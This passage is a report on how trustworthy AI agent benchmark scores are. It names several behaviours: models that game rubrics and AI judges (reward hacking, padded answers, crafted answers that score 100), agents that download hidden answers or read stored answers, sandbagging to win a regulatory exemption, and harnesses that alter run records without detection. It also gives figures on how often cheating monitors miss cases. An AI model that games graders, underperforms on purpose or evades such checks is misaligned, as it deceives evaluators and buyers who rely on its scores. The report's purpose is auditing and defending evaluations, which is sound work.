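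*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores during training. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the model was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

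One remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The best scores during training hardly changed, so the method mainly slows the later decline. It still leaves gaps of about 30 and 38 points, and each result comes from a single training run.

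### Attacking a rubric directly

A model that can read a rubric can exploit it without being trained to. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 AI models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. An attack counted as successful if the answer scored at least as high as an honest one and a separate check found claims in it that the evidence didn't support.

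One question called for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet's rubric gave full credit for answering 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the evidence supported no estimate, scored 36.

Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 questions, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 especially difficult questions, no attack succeeded against rubrics based on a list of what an honest answer could claim. Those rubrics drew on an answer key, so they show that a sound rubric is possible, but not that one is easy for an evaluator to write. The attack rates are also uncertain, since changing only the model that checked for unsupported claims raised the success rate from 33% to 76% on the same 45 rubrics and attacks.

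RubricArmor, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, uses such attacks to repair rubrics before anyone trains on them. One AI agent writes a bad answer that gets full marks, a judge confirms that the answer is bad, and another agent revises the rubric to catch it. In tests on pairs of answers where the better one was known, the repaired rubrics picked it 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the model only criticised its own rubric, without writing a bad answer, the figure was 71.7%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repaired rubrics still got nearly a quarter of the pairs wrong, and the judge's mistakes can end up in the rubric.

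### From training experiments to published benchmarks

A developer can tune an agent to a published rubric without training the model, by rewriting the agent's instructions, trying several versions and publishing the best result. The results on over-crediting and ImpossibleRubrics involve no training, so they apply more directly here than the finding that exploitation rises over hundreds of training steps. But in ImpossibleRubrics, the attacker could tailor each answer to one rubric. An agent taking a normal test doesn't see the rubric, and its developer has to find instructions that earn points across many tasks.

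The closest evidence is Wahi's account of a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions for reviewing legal clauses, while an AI judge graded the agent's explanations. The program found that the judge favored certain terms and added an instruction to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding problems. The account comes from one engineer and relies on small test sets, but it shows that editing instructions alone can produce a large false improvement.

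In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi argues that training is not always more dangerous than editing instructions or choosing the best of several outputs. Training can change a model's behaviour further, but a short instruction may be enough if the trick is close to what the model already does. The argument is mathematical, and the paper includes no new experiments on language models, but it suggests which points on a published benchmark are easiest to game. In the ten-point example, a single instruction to cite sources, use standard headings and mention a limitation would earn six points on every report. The agent would still have to solve each task to earn the four points for the right conclusion. None of these experiments shows how much developers have inflated their published scores this way.

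### Scorecards for disclosure

Ratings of how well papers or agents document their tests also use rubrics, and most of the criteria measure only whether something is present. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit, for example, a false statement about cost would have received the same mark as a true one.

Conferences have run into this problem with reproducibility checklists. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) describes one that asked authors whether their paper included certain information but didn't require them to include it. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, papers with "yes" answers to many of the checklist questions were more likely to be accepted. This may be because better papers have better documentation, but authors who know about the pattern still have a reason to tick "yes". *Computer Science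 Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that someone who invented their results could tick every box. In 2024, NeurIPS tried an AI assistant that compared the checklist answers with the paper's text. It could confirm that a paper claimed to report error bars, but not that anyone had calculated them.

Checklists prompt honest authors to share more. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) reports that over 75% of submissions in the NeurIPS program included materials for reproducing the work. It also notes that researchers have rarely tested whether a good checklist score predicts a successful reproduction. Without that evidence, a disclosure score shows only how much documentation was submitted.

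Counting the completed fields on a disclosure form can reward bad entries. A developer who fills in all 15 fields, but guesses the cost and links to an empty folder of run records, scores 100%, while one who fills in 11 fields and supplies working records scores 73%. A better scorecard would label each entry "stated" or "confirmed", using "confirmed" only after someone had opened the records or recalculated the number. That takes more work, and some claims, such as what a company did to check its training data, would have to stay "stated". Even an unconfirmed entry has some value, because a specific false claim is easier to expose later than a blank.

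### What the remedies cost

Checking the outcome is the best remedy where it is possible. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found that a judge reading an agent's transcript accepted 40% of changes that had made the work worse. The same judge did not have this problem on another task, where the transcript showed whether the work met its specification. An outcome check does not reduce transparency, since the evaluator can publish both the check and the final state it examined. But it can miss how the agent reached that state. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) regraded customer-service runs to require proper procedure as well as the right result, and GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%. Grading the procedure again required an AI judge. Outcome checks also cannot determine whether a report's argument is sound.

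Hiding some of the criteria makes it harder to tune an agent to them, but, as with secret test tasks, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If the ivermectin rubric had been hidden, nobody outside could have seen that it rewards a bad inference. An evaluator could publish the general kinds of criteria and their weights, keep the details secret during the test, and release the full rubric when it retires the questions. It could also plant a question that an agent can pass only by cheating, though this works only while the planted question stays secret. Wahi's team had one by accident, a contract case whose answer key treated a full stop as a serious violation. Agents that scored 47 out of 47 had passed this case, which was a sign of cheating, and they turned out to have read stored answers.

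Using several AI judges helps less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones would, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On 5.1% of the items, all nine were wrong. If their errors were independent, averaging the nine would cut the random error to a third of a single judge's, but with 2.2 effective votes it falls only to about two-thirds. Requiring all the judges to agree would reduce undeserved passes but reject more good work. The evaluator should publish each judge's verdict so that readers can see disagreements, although they won't be able to repeat the grading once a company withdraws one of the models.

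Expert spot checks can catch mistakes that AI judges share. *Beyond Task Completion* reports a hand check of 150 randomly chosen verdicts that found 89.3% correct, which puts the judge's true accuracy between about 84% and 94%. Each check needs a fresh sample, because a judge tuned on one sample may do worse on other cases. Wahi tuned a judge on 15 software projects until it matched the reference scores 80% of the time, but the match fell to 51.9% on the full set of 54. Experts are expensive, and their judgments are hard for others to repeat unless the evaluator publishes the cases and the reasons.

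Evaluators with a limited budget can use it better by first checking the runs that the judge passed. In Quinn and colleagues' test, the improved judge passed only eight of the 62 runs. An expert who reviewed those eight would have found that six were failures.

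## Can a score be checked from the published records?

An outsider can check some published scores without running any agents. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, audited two carefully maintained leaderboards, Princeton's HAL and the one for the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. Liu found four errors in a few days using only the published files. Each error had produced a believable number, so nobody could have noticed it from the leaderboard alone.

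### Four errors in two leaderboards

HAL's general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower than a harness written for τ-bench, across nine models and the 41 airline tasks that use the airline's database. But τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, for example when the agent transfers the customer to a person. The general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and stopped, so the grader never ran and HAL stored the run as a failure. Only 51% of its runs reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other harness. Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and graded the runs that had not been graded, which raised the general-purpose harness's score from 30% to 43% and closed the gap.

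Most of that gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. τ-bench passes an agent on these tasks if it leaves the database unchanged, which is why an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 runs that newly passed, the agent had made the required change. The regraded scores compare the two harnesses fairly, but only this smaller increase is firm evidence that agents had done work HAL didn't credit.

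A published score can be far from the true one when some runs are ungraded. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, the grader marks 50 of them, and 35 pass, giving a published score of 35%. The true score could be anywhere from 35%, if all the ungraded runs failed, to 85%, if they all succeeded. Assuming that they succeeded as often as the graded runs gives 70%, but that assumption can be badly wrong. In HAL's general-purpose harness, roughly 59% of the graded runs passed, compared with about 27% of the others once Liu had graded them.

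HAL's costs were also unreliable. Its software logged some model calls in two nested layers of code and counted both. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. HAL listed one test of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98 when the true cost was $74.99. Because the error affects only some agents, it can change which ones look like good value. HAL's CORE-Bench costs of $412 and $87 for two Claude agents may include this error, though even half of $412 is more than twice $87.

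τ-bench's run records can include actions that the agent never took. The grader carries out the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct final state, and this adds the grader's steps to the list of the agent's actions. Liu found such steps in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the record showed the complete correct sequence. In the audit, Liu at first looked for the grader's steps only at the end of each record, missed 73 graded runs as a result, and had to publish a correction.

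The largest error came from τ²-bench's command for regrading old runs. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode that needs the customer's tools, and the command identifies this mode by the name of one agent. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt their environment without those tools. Many of the replayed actions then failed, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command printed warnings but still gave a score. Even a correct regrade can change a ranking. When τ²-bench announced fixes to its banking grader, Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth to a tie for fifth.

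Liu proposes that leaderboards publish four things, each of which takes only a few lines of code:

- the share of runs that reached the grader
- the cost with each call counted once, and its ratio to the total across all layers (a ratio of exactly two suggests double counting)
- a label on every recorded action showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it
- the exact versions of the grader and tasks, with a list of changed results after any regrade

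The HAL team confirmed its three errors within five weeks and added warnings to its website. It now describes the general-purpose harness's airline scores as lower bounds, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56.0% in that harness may not be a true tie with o4-mini's 56.0% in another. But the old numbers were still posted in early November, and people who had already downloaded the records wouldn't see the warnings. Liu therefore suggests including a list of known errors in the download.

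Liu's audit is strong evidence that open records make it possible to find errors, but it also shows that someone still has to recalculate the results. An audit of two leaderboards can't show how common such errors are. Other benchmarks may have similar errors, because they also grade runs only when they end and log calls in several layers.

### Reviewing run records for cheating

Recalculating a score doesn't reveal how the agent earned it. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to work out which telecom records referred to the same customer. One agent wrote a program to match the records, and another downloaded the hidden answers. Both passed, and only their run records showed the difference.

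Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators should always read run records, because designers can't foresee every shortcut. Records can also show that a score is too low. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks. One model had an unusual number of records that were about 800 messages long, in which nearly all of its messages were refusals. In at least 30% of its attempts, the model refused to engage with the task, and the score counted those attempts as failures.

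In a case study of τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents therefore averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, which is why removing them nearly doubled the score. The team focused its review on failed runs, which was suitable for finding unfair failures but not undeserved passes, so the higher score could still include some undeserved passes.

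Evaluators rarely have time to read thousands of long records, so they use AI reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each record. Each model gets the intended solution, the original grade, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. It then rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI reports cases where the average confidence is at least 5.

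CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases a reviewer misses. Giving the reviewers the intended solution made them considerably more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where the answer may be hidden in many legitimate ways. CAISI gives no error rate for the system.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to measure the share of cheating that an AI reviewer catches. People who haven't seen the AI's verdicts should label a sample of runs, including some that it didn't flag. Suppose the reviewer flags 40 of 1,000 runs and people confirm 30 of them. They then read 200 of the 960 unflagged runs and find two more cases. That suggests the reviewer missed about 10 cases in total and caught roughly three-quarters of the cheating. But with only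 two missed cases in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 47% to 96%, and narrowing that range would mean reading many more unflagged runs.

Error rates for detecting cheating are available for two collections of Terminal-Bench runs. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* has 1,000 labelled runs: 469 with cheating by the harness, 373 with cheating by the model, four refusals and 154 clean runs. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives results for another collection, in which researchers had told agents to cheat. The table also includes the AI reviewers whose judgments of faulty tasks Kirgis and colleagues compared with their own.

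| AI reviewer | What it looked for | Real cases found | False alarms among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Cheating by the model, Harbor's set | 366 of 370 | 2 of 158 |
| GPT-5.4 | Cheating, with the instruction to cheat visible | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Cheating, with that instruction removed | 62% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Faulty airline tasks | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Faulty airline tasks | 24 of 25 | 9 of 25 |

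GPT-5.4-mini also found 466 of 467 cases of cheating by the harness, with no false alarms. Results elsewhere will probably be worse than these. Most of Harbor's runs came from DebugML, the group that exposed ForgeCode, so the same few tricks may appear many times, and Harbor doesn't explain how the labels were checked. The 62% figure is a better guide to ordinary tests, where there is no instruction to cheat that would expose the agent. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found an AI judge highly effective, but specifically in unambiguous cases.

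Where cheating is rare, even Harbor's low rate of false alarms would make many flags wrong. If 1% of 10,000 runs involved cheating, a reviewer with GPT-5.4-mini's error rates would flag about 99 of the 100 cheating runs and about 125 honest ones. If a leaderboard automatically failed every flagged run, more than half of the runs it failed would be honest.

### Who writes the record

All of these reviews assume that the record is complete and true. The harness usually writes that record, and the people running the test control the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

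Records can be incomplete even when nobody is dishonest. The coding harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection, so a reader can't tell that the first attempt was rejected. The harness left out replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model.

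Dai and colleagues then falsified records to test whether the changes would be detected. Their harness protected its log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so that any later edit is visible. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, because verification detects only changes made after the harness writes the record.

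Readers did little better. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged as altered 49% of the changed records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the changed records but also 42% of the untouched ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the changed records and 10% of the untouched ones.

A separate log worked much better. Software outside the harness recorded every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed. A mechanical comparison of this log with the harness's record found 64 of 66 alterations. It reported no invented or altered entries in 84 untouched records, and the researchers had fixed the comparison's rules before those runs began. The log took up between 1.1 and 2.8 times as much space as the records. It has gaps, such as the text of the last tool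 output, which never goes back to the model.

Whoever keeps that log must also be honest. Dai and colleagues compared their log with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. This comparison is a good safeguard when a university tests a commercial model. It is much weaker when a developer tests its own model, because the same company controls the harness, the log and the provider's copies. In that case, an independent party would have to keep the log. The study used short tasks and deliberate alterations, so it is not evidence that developers have falsified the records behind published scores.

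### Discarded runs and preregistration

A developer could run a test ten times and publish a complete, truthful record of only the best run. Readers could not tell from that record that the other nine runs took place. A run record also doesn't show what was in a model's training data, so when an agent goes straight to the right answer, readers can't tell whether it memorised the answer or is good at the task.

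Preregistration can reveal discarded runs. Before testing, the evaluator publishes a dated plan that names the model, harness, tasks, number of runs and reporting rule. Readers can then see whether the evaluator changed the plan or never reported a result. But the evaluator could still have tried the test in private before publishing the plan.

Researchers can rule that out by registering their plans before the model exists, as in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026). (P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result.) On 25 March 2026 the researchers committed to their datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules and criteria for which future models to include. They then tested the six eligible models that came out. A developer can't give the same assurance about its own model, because it has access to it long before the release.

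Preregistration costs little money, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers generally recommend it even though it can make projects longer and more stressful. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because researchers can easily keep trying until something works. It makes this argument in response to the objection that registering such experiments is pointless. The argument also holds for agent scores, since even ten equally good variants can yield a best score a couple of points above their average.

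### Hashes, trusted hardware and mathematical proofs

A maintainer can publish the hash of a secret task set before a test and the tasks themselves a year later, so that anyone can confirm they are the same tasks. This takes almost no effort. Short or predictable content needs random data, called a salt, added before hashing, because otherwise people could guess the content and compare hashes. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) uses this method to make an AI judge commit to a score before it is told which model wrote the answer. Without a salt, anyone could work out a score from 1 to 10 by hashing all ten possibilities.

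A hash can't show that a particular model produced a result, but trusted hardware can. It runs the test in a sealed, encrypted part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built such a system, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025). The developer loads an encrypted model, the auditor loads encrypted tasks and test code, and neither sees the other's secrets. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that links hashes of the model, tasks and code to the score. The statement then goes into a public log.

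Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on single-question tests. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the unprotected processor. At the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens a second, an agent that writes 10 million tokens over 500 tasks would need about 63 days on one machine, compared with 14 hours on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the extra cost to about five times. Users would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and an agent's harness and working environment would need protection too.

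Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust a manufacturer. They let a developer prove that a model with a particular hash gave certain outputs, without revealing the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, tried this on a language model with 250,000 parameters, about 32,000 times smaller than the Llama model. Proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file, although checking the proof took less than three seconds. At that rate, one machine would need about 880 years to prove 10 million tokens. The work can run in parallel, and proving may have become faster since 2024, but the method would have to improve enormously to cover a leading agent. A complete proof would also have to cover the agent's tools and the grader.

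Hashes and trusted hardware could together show that a model wasn't trained on the test tasks. The developer would publish a hash of the finished model before anyone writes the tasks, and the hardware would later confirm that the tested model matches the hash. The developer could still have trained the model on similar tasks.

### Public checks on secret tasks

Google DeepMind has already let outsiders test a closed model on secret questions in this way. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one on a private safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons and one on private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. Encrypted hardware kept the model hidden from the evaluators and the questions hidden from Google. The tests looked for harmful content and didn't involve agents, but they show that a large developer will accept this arrangement for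 at least one of its smaller models.

A maintainer could let the public check part of a secret test without special hardware. Before testing, it would publish a separate salted hash for each of 500 tasks and its grader. After the test, it would do the same for every run record and grade. An outsider would then choose 50 tasks at random, and the maintainer would reveal them along with their records. Anyone could compare these with the hashes and regrade the runs. If the maintainer had falsified 25 grades, the sample would include at least one of them 93% of the time. A single false grade would have a 10% chance of appearing.

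CAISI also suggests sharing records for a representative subset of tasks to keep the rest secret. The maintainer would have to replace the 50 revealed tasks, but readers could look for problems that no hash or signed statement would expose. For example, an agent that does nothing scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. Trusted hardware would have certified that score, but someone reading 50 of the tasks might well have noticed that many required no action.

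## Should disclosure and audit be voluntary or required by law?

A benchmark's maintainer can let the public check a sample of its secret tasks, and a developer can publish its run records, but in most cases nobody can make them do it. People disagree about whether the law should require it.

Supporters of legal duties argue that companies won't volunteer information that hurts them. Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society said afterward that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm from AI. Pascal was talking about safety in general, but his reasoning also applies to scores. A developer that admits it ran a test ten times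 and published the best result may lose customers to a competitor that did the same without disclosing it. Leaderboard rules don't solve this, because a developer can still publish any score in its own launch announcement.

Economists' standard reply is that competition forces disclosure even without a law, but this works only if buyers notice what is missing and can trust what they read. If buyers assume the worst about a silent company, the company with the best record will publish it. The next best must then publish too, to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until only the worst stays silent. But Reuel and colleagues' results suggest that buyers can rarely find all the basic test settings in one place.

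Opponents of legal duties point out that methods for testing agents change faster than the law. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a law passed that spring requiring SWE-Bench Pro scores would have been out of date by summer. The Trump administration also prefers cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

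When paperwork is required, completing it can also become the goal, as conference checklists have shown. A fine for blank fields gives a company a strong reason to fill them in, but little extra reason to do so truthfully unless someone checks.

The pace of change is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks and pass marks out of the law. The law could still reasonably require developers to keep run records, count crashes and say who ran the test, since those duties would make sense for any benchmark.

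### What the laws and codes require

Existing rules mostly concern severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering benchmark scores. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to document their evaluation results, criteria and metrics, and to show this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The public has no right to see it.

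An optional code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Developers may show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (the result is informative about behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. These requirements are sensible because a score can be reproducible without being valid.

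But the chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it covers those models, "not AI systems". Under the chapter, these developers should consider the software that people may put around a model, but a company that builds only a harness has no duties.

The code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate a model, but Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. One is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, and the other is for models "similarly safe" to one that already complies, as judged partly by comparable benchmark performance. A developer seeking the second exemption would not want its new model to score much higher than the earlier model on tests of dangerous abilities. Anyone checking those scores should therefore look for underperformance, which audits designed to catch inflated scores could easily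 miss.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow in January 2027. Their main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, for each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the California and New York requirements for both documents as identical, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists much the same requirements for Illinois.

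| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must disclose about tests | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Methods and results, mainly to the AI Office | AI Office; outside evaluators under the code, with exemptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
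| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Attorney general; no required audit | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Same as California | New state office and attorney general; no required audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Mainly large frontier developers | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit | Independent auditor from 2028; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
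| White House accord | The six companies that signed | No test results | Outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the company's board | None |

None of the three state laws explicitly requires a model report to include the harness, the number of runs or the reporting rule. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have made developers keep enough detail about their safety tests for third parties to replicate them, but the amended act follows California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment had removed a requirement to hire outside auditors. The state's Department of Financial Services can still consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for run counts and settings without a new law.

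A coding score in a launch table will usually fall outside all of these rules. A score on a hacking test is more likely to be covered, because a developer may use it as evidence that a model is safe to release. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly used a faulty hacking score to reassure the public might break that rule.

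The laws also don't cover many of the people who publish agent scores. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York doesn't count companies as frontier developers if they only build applications on other developers' models. Terminal-Bench's confirmed cases of answers in the harness came from companies that build agents, so extending the disclosure rules to every benchmark score would still not cover such companies.

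The fines are small for the companies that the state laws do cover. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and far less for the largest developers. The effect on reputation may matter more.

### Auditors without a rulebook

The White House accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

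In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor may then start work before the standards exist, and has no deadline for finishing.

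The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could both fulfil it with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods, state what they left out and submit to independent quality review. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that could gain business from such rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

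Illinois has a more specific law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. According to the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must also have appropriate experience and access to all necessary materials.

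Another firm, Cooley (2026), may be too optimistic in seeing this as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. Wilson Sonsini says the audit checks compliance with the law's framework requirements, and each developer writes its own framework. The law sets the topics, which include risk assessment, cybersecurity and outside evaluations, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Within those topics, a vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every evaluation it had promised without learning whether the graders worked.

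The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to report bad news. Licensing could help, because a lenient auditor could lose its licence. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", under which the government would license and oversee independent verification organisations. A Virginia law directs officials to study a similar system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are considering a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers.

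If federal rules arrive, they could replace some state audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois will list federal requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own, and that complying with those could satisfy the state's audit duty. This would reduce duplication, provided that officials compare what the auditors examine, not just whether both rules require an audit. Disclosure is less of a problem for companies that operate nationally, because the three state laws are already very similar. OpenAI has endorsed their shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

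Private standards for testing agents are also appearing. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and a body called AIUC. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Frequent retesting suits products that change often. A buyer could use such a certificate to learn about an agent's risks and controls, but would need other evidence to trust the agent's benchmark score.

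### Guidance from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance for companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted practices for benchmark evaluations, and NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to look for cheating in their run records and share what they find.

NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* describes a tool for checking research agents. The agent writes a report from a fixed set of documents, and an AI judge compares each cited claim with the source passage. One probe checks whether the passage supports the claim. Another checks for selective quotation or lost uncertainty, such as "suggests" becoming "proves". A third checks whether the evidence is strong enough for a claim that broad. Because the documents don't change and the code is public, others can repeat the check.

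An auditor could use these probes now, if people also checked a sample of the AI judge's verdicts. But NIST plans to let agents use the probes' feedback to correct their reports before submitting them. That may well improve the reports, but an agent could keep revising until its report passed, so the probes would be a poor independent test and the auditor would need a different judge.

### False claims about accuracy

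Consumer-protection law can apply to scores that the AI safety laws don't cover. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the company had built the tool's model for academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers.

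Workado took a score that might have been reasonable for one kind of task and advertised it for all kinds. Its product was not an agent, but a company selling agents could easily make the same mistake. The FTC did not need a law about AI benchmarks to object, and the rule it applied also covers a small company that builds harnesses.

This kind of enforcement works one case at a time, usually after customers have already relied on the claim. It is also harder to use against a score that is accurate but easy to misread. GPT-6 Astra did score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, so a regulator would have to show that the way OpenAI presented the comparison misled buyers about something that affected their decision. A regulator would have a much easier case against a company that hid answers in its harness and advertised the resulting score. Enforcement also depends on political priorities. Duball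 observes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC.

### What an auditor could examine now

An auditor inside a company can find discarded runs that outsiders usually can't. The company's records of computing use and model calls should show whether it ran a test once or ten times. The auditor could compare those records with the harness's own log, regrade the saved outputs and recalculate the cost. With access to the training data, the auditor could also search it for the test tasks. These checks don't require agreement on which benchmark is best.

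Checking every score would be expensive, but checking a sample can be quite effective. If five of the 40 scores in a launch table are wrong, an auditor who checks eight at random and can recognise an error has a 69% chance of finding at least one. The auditor should probably start with the internal benchmarks, though, because nobody outside the company can rerun those.

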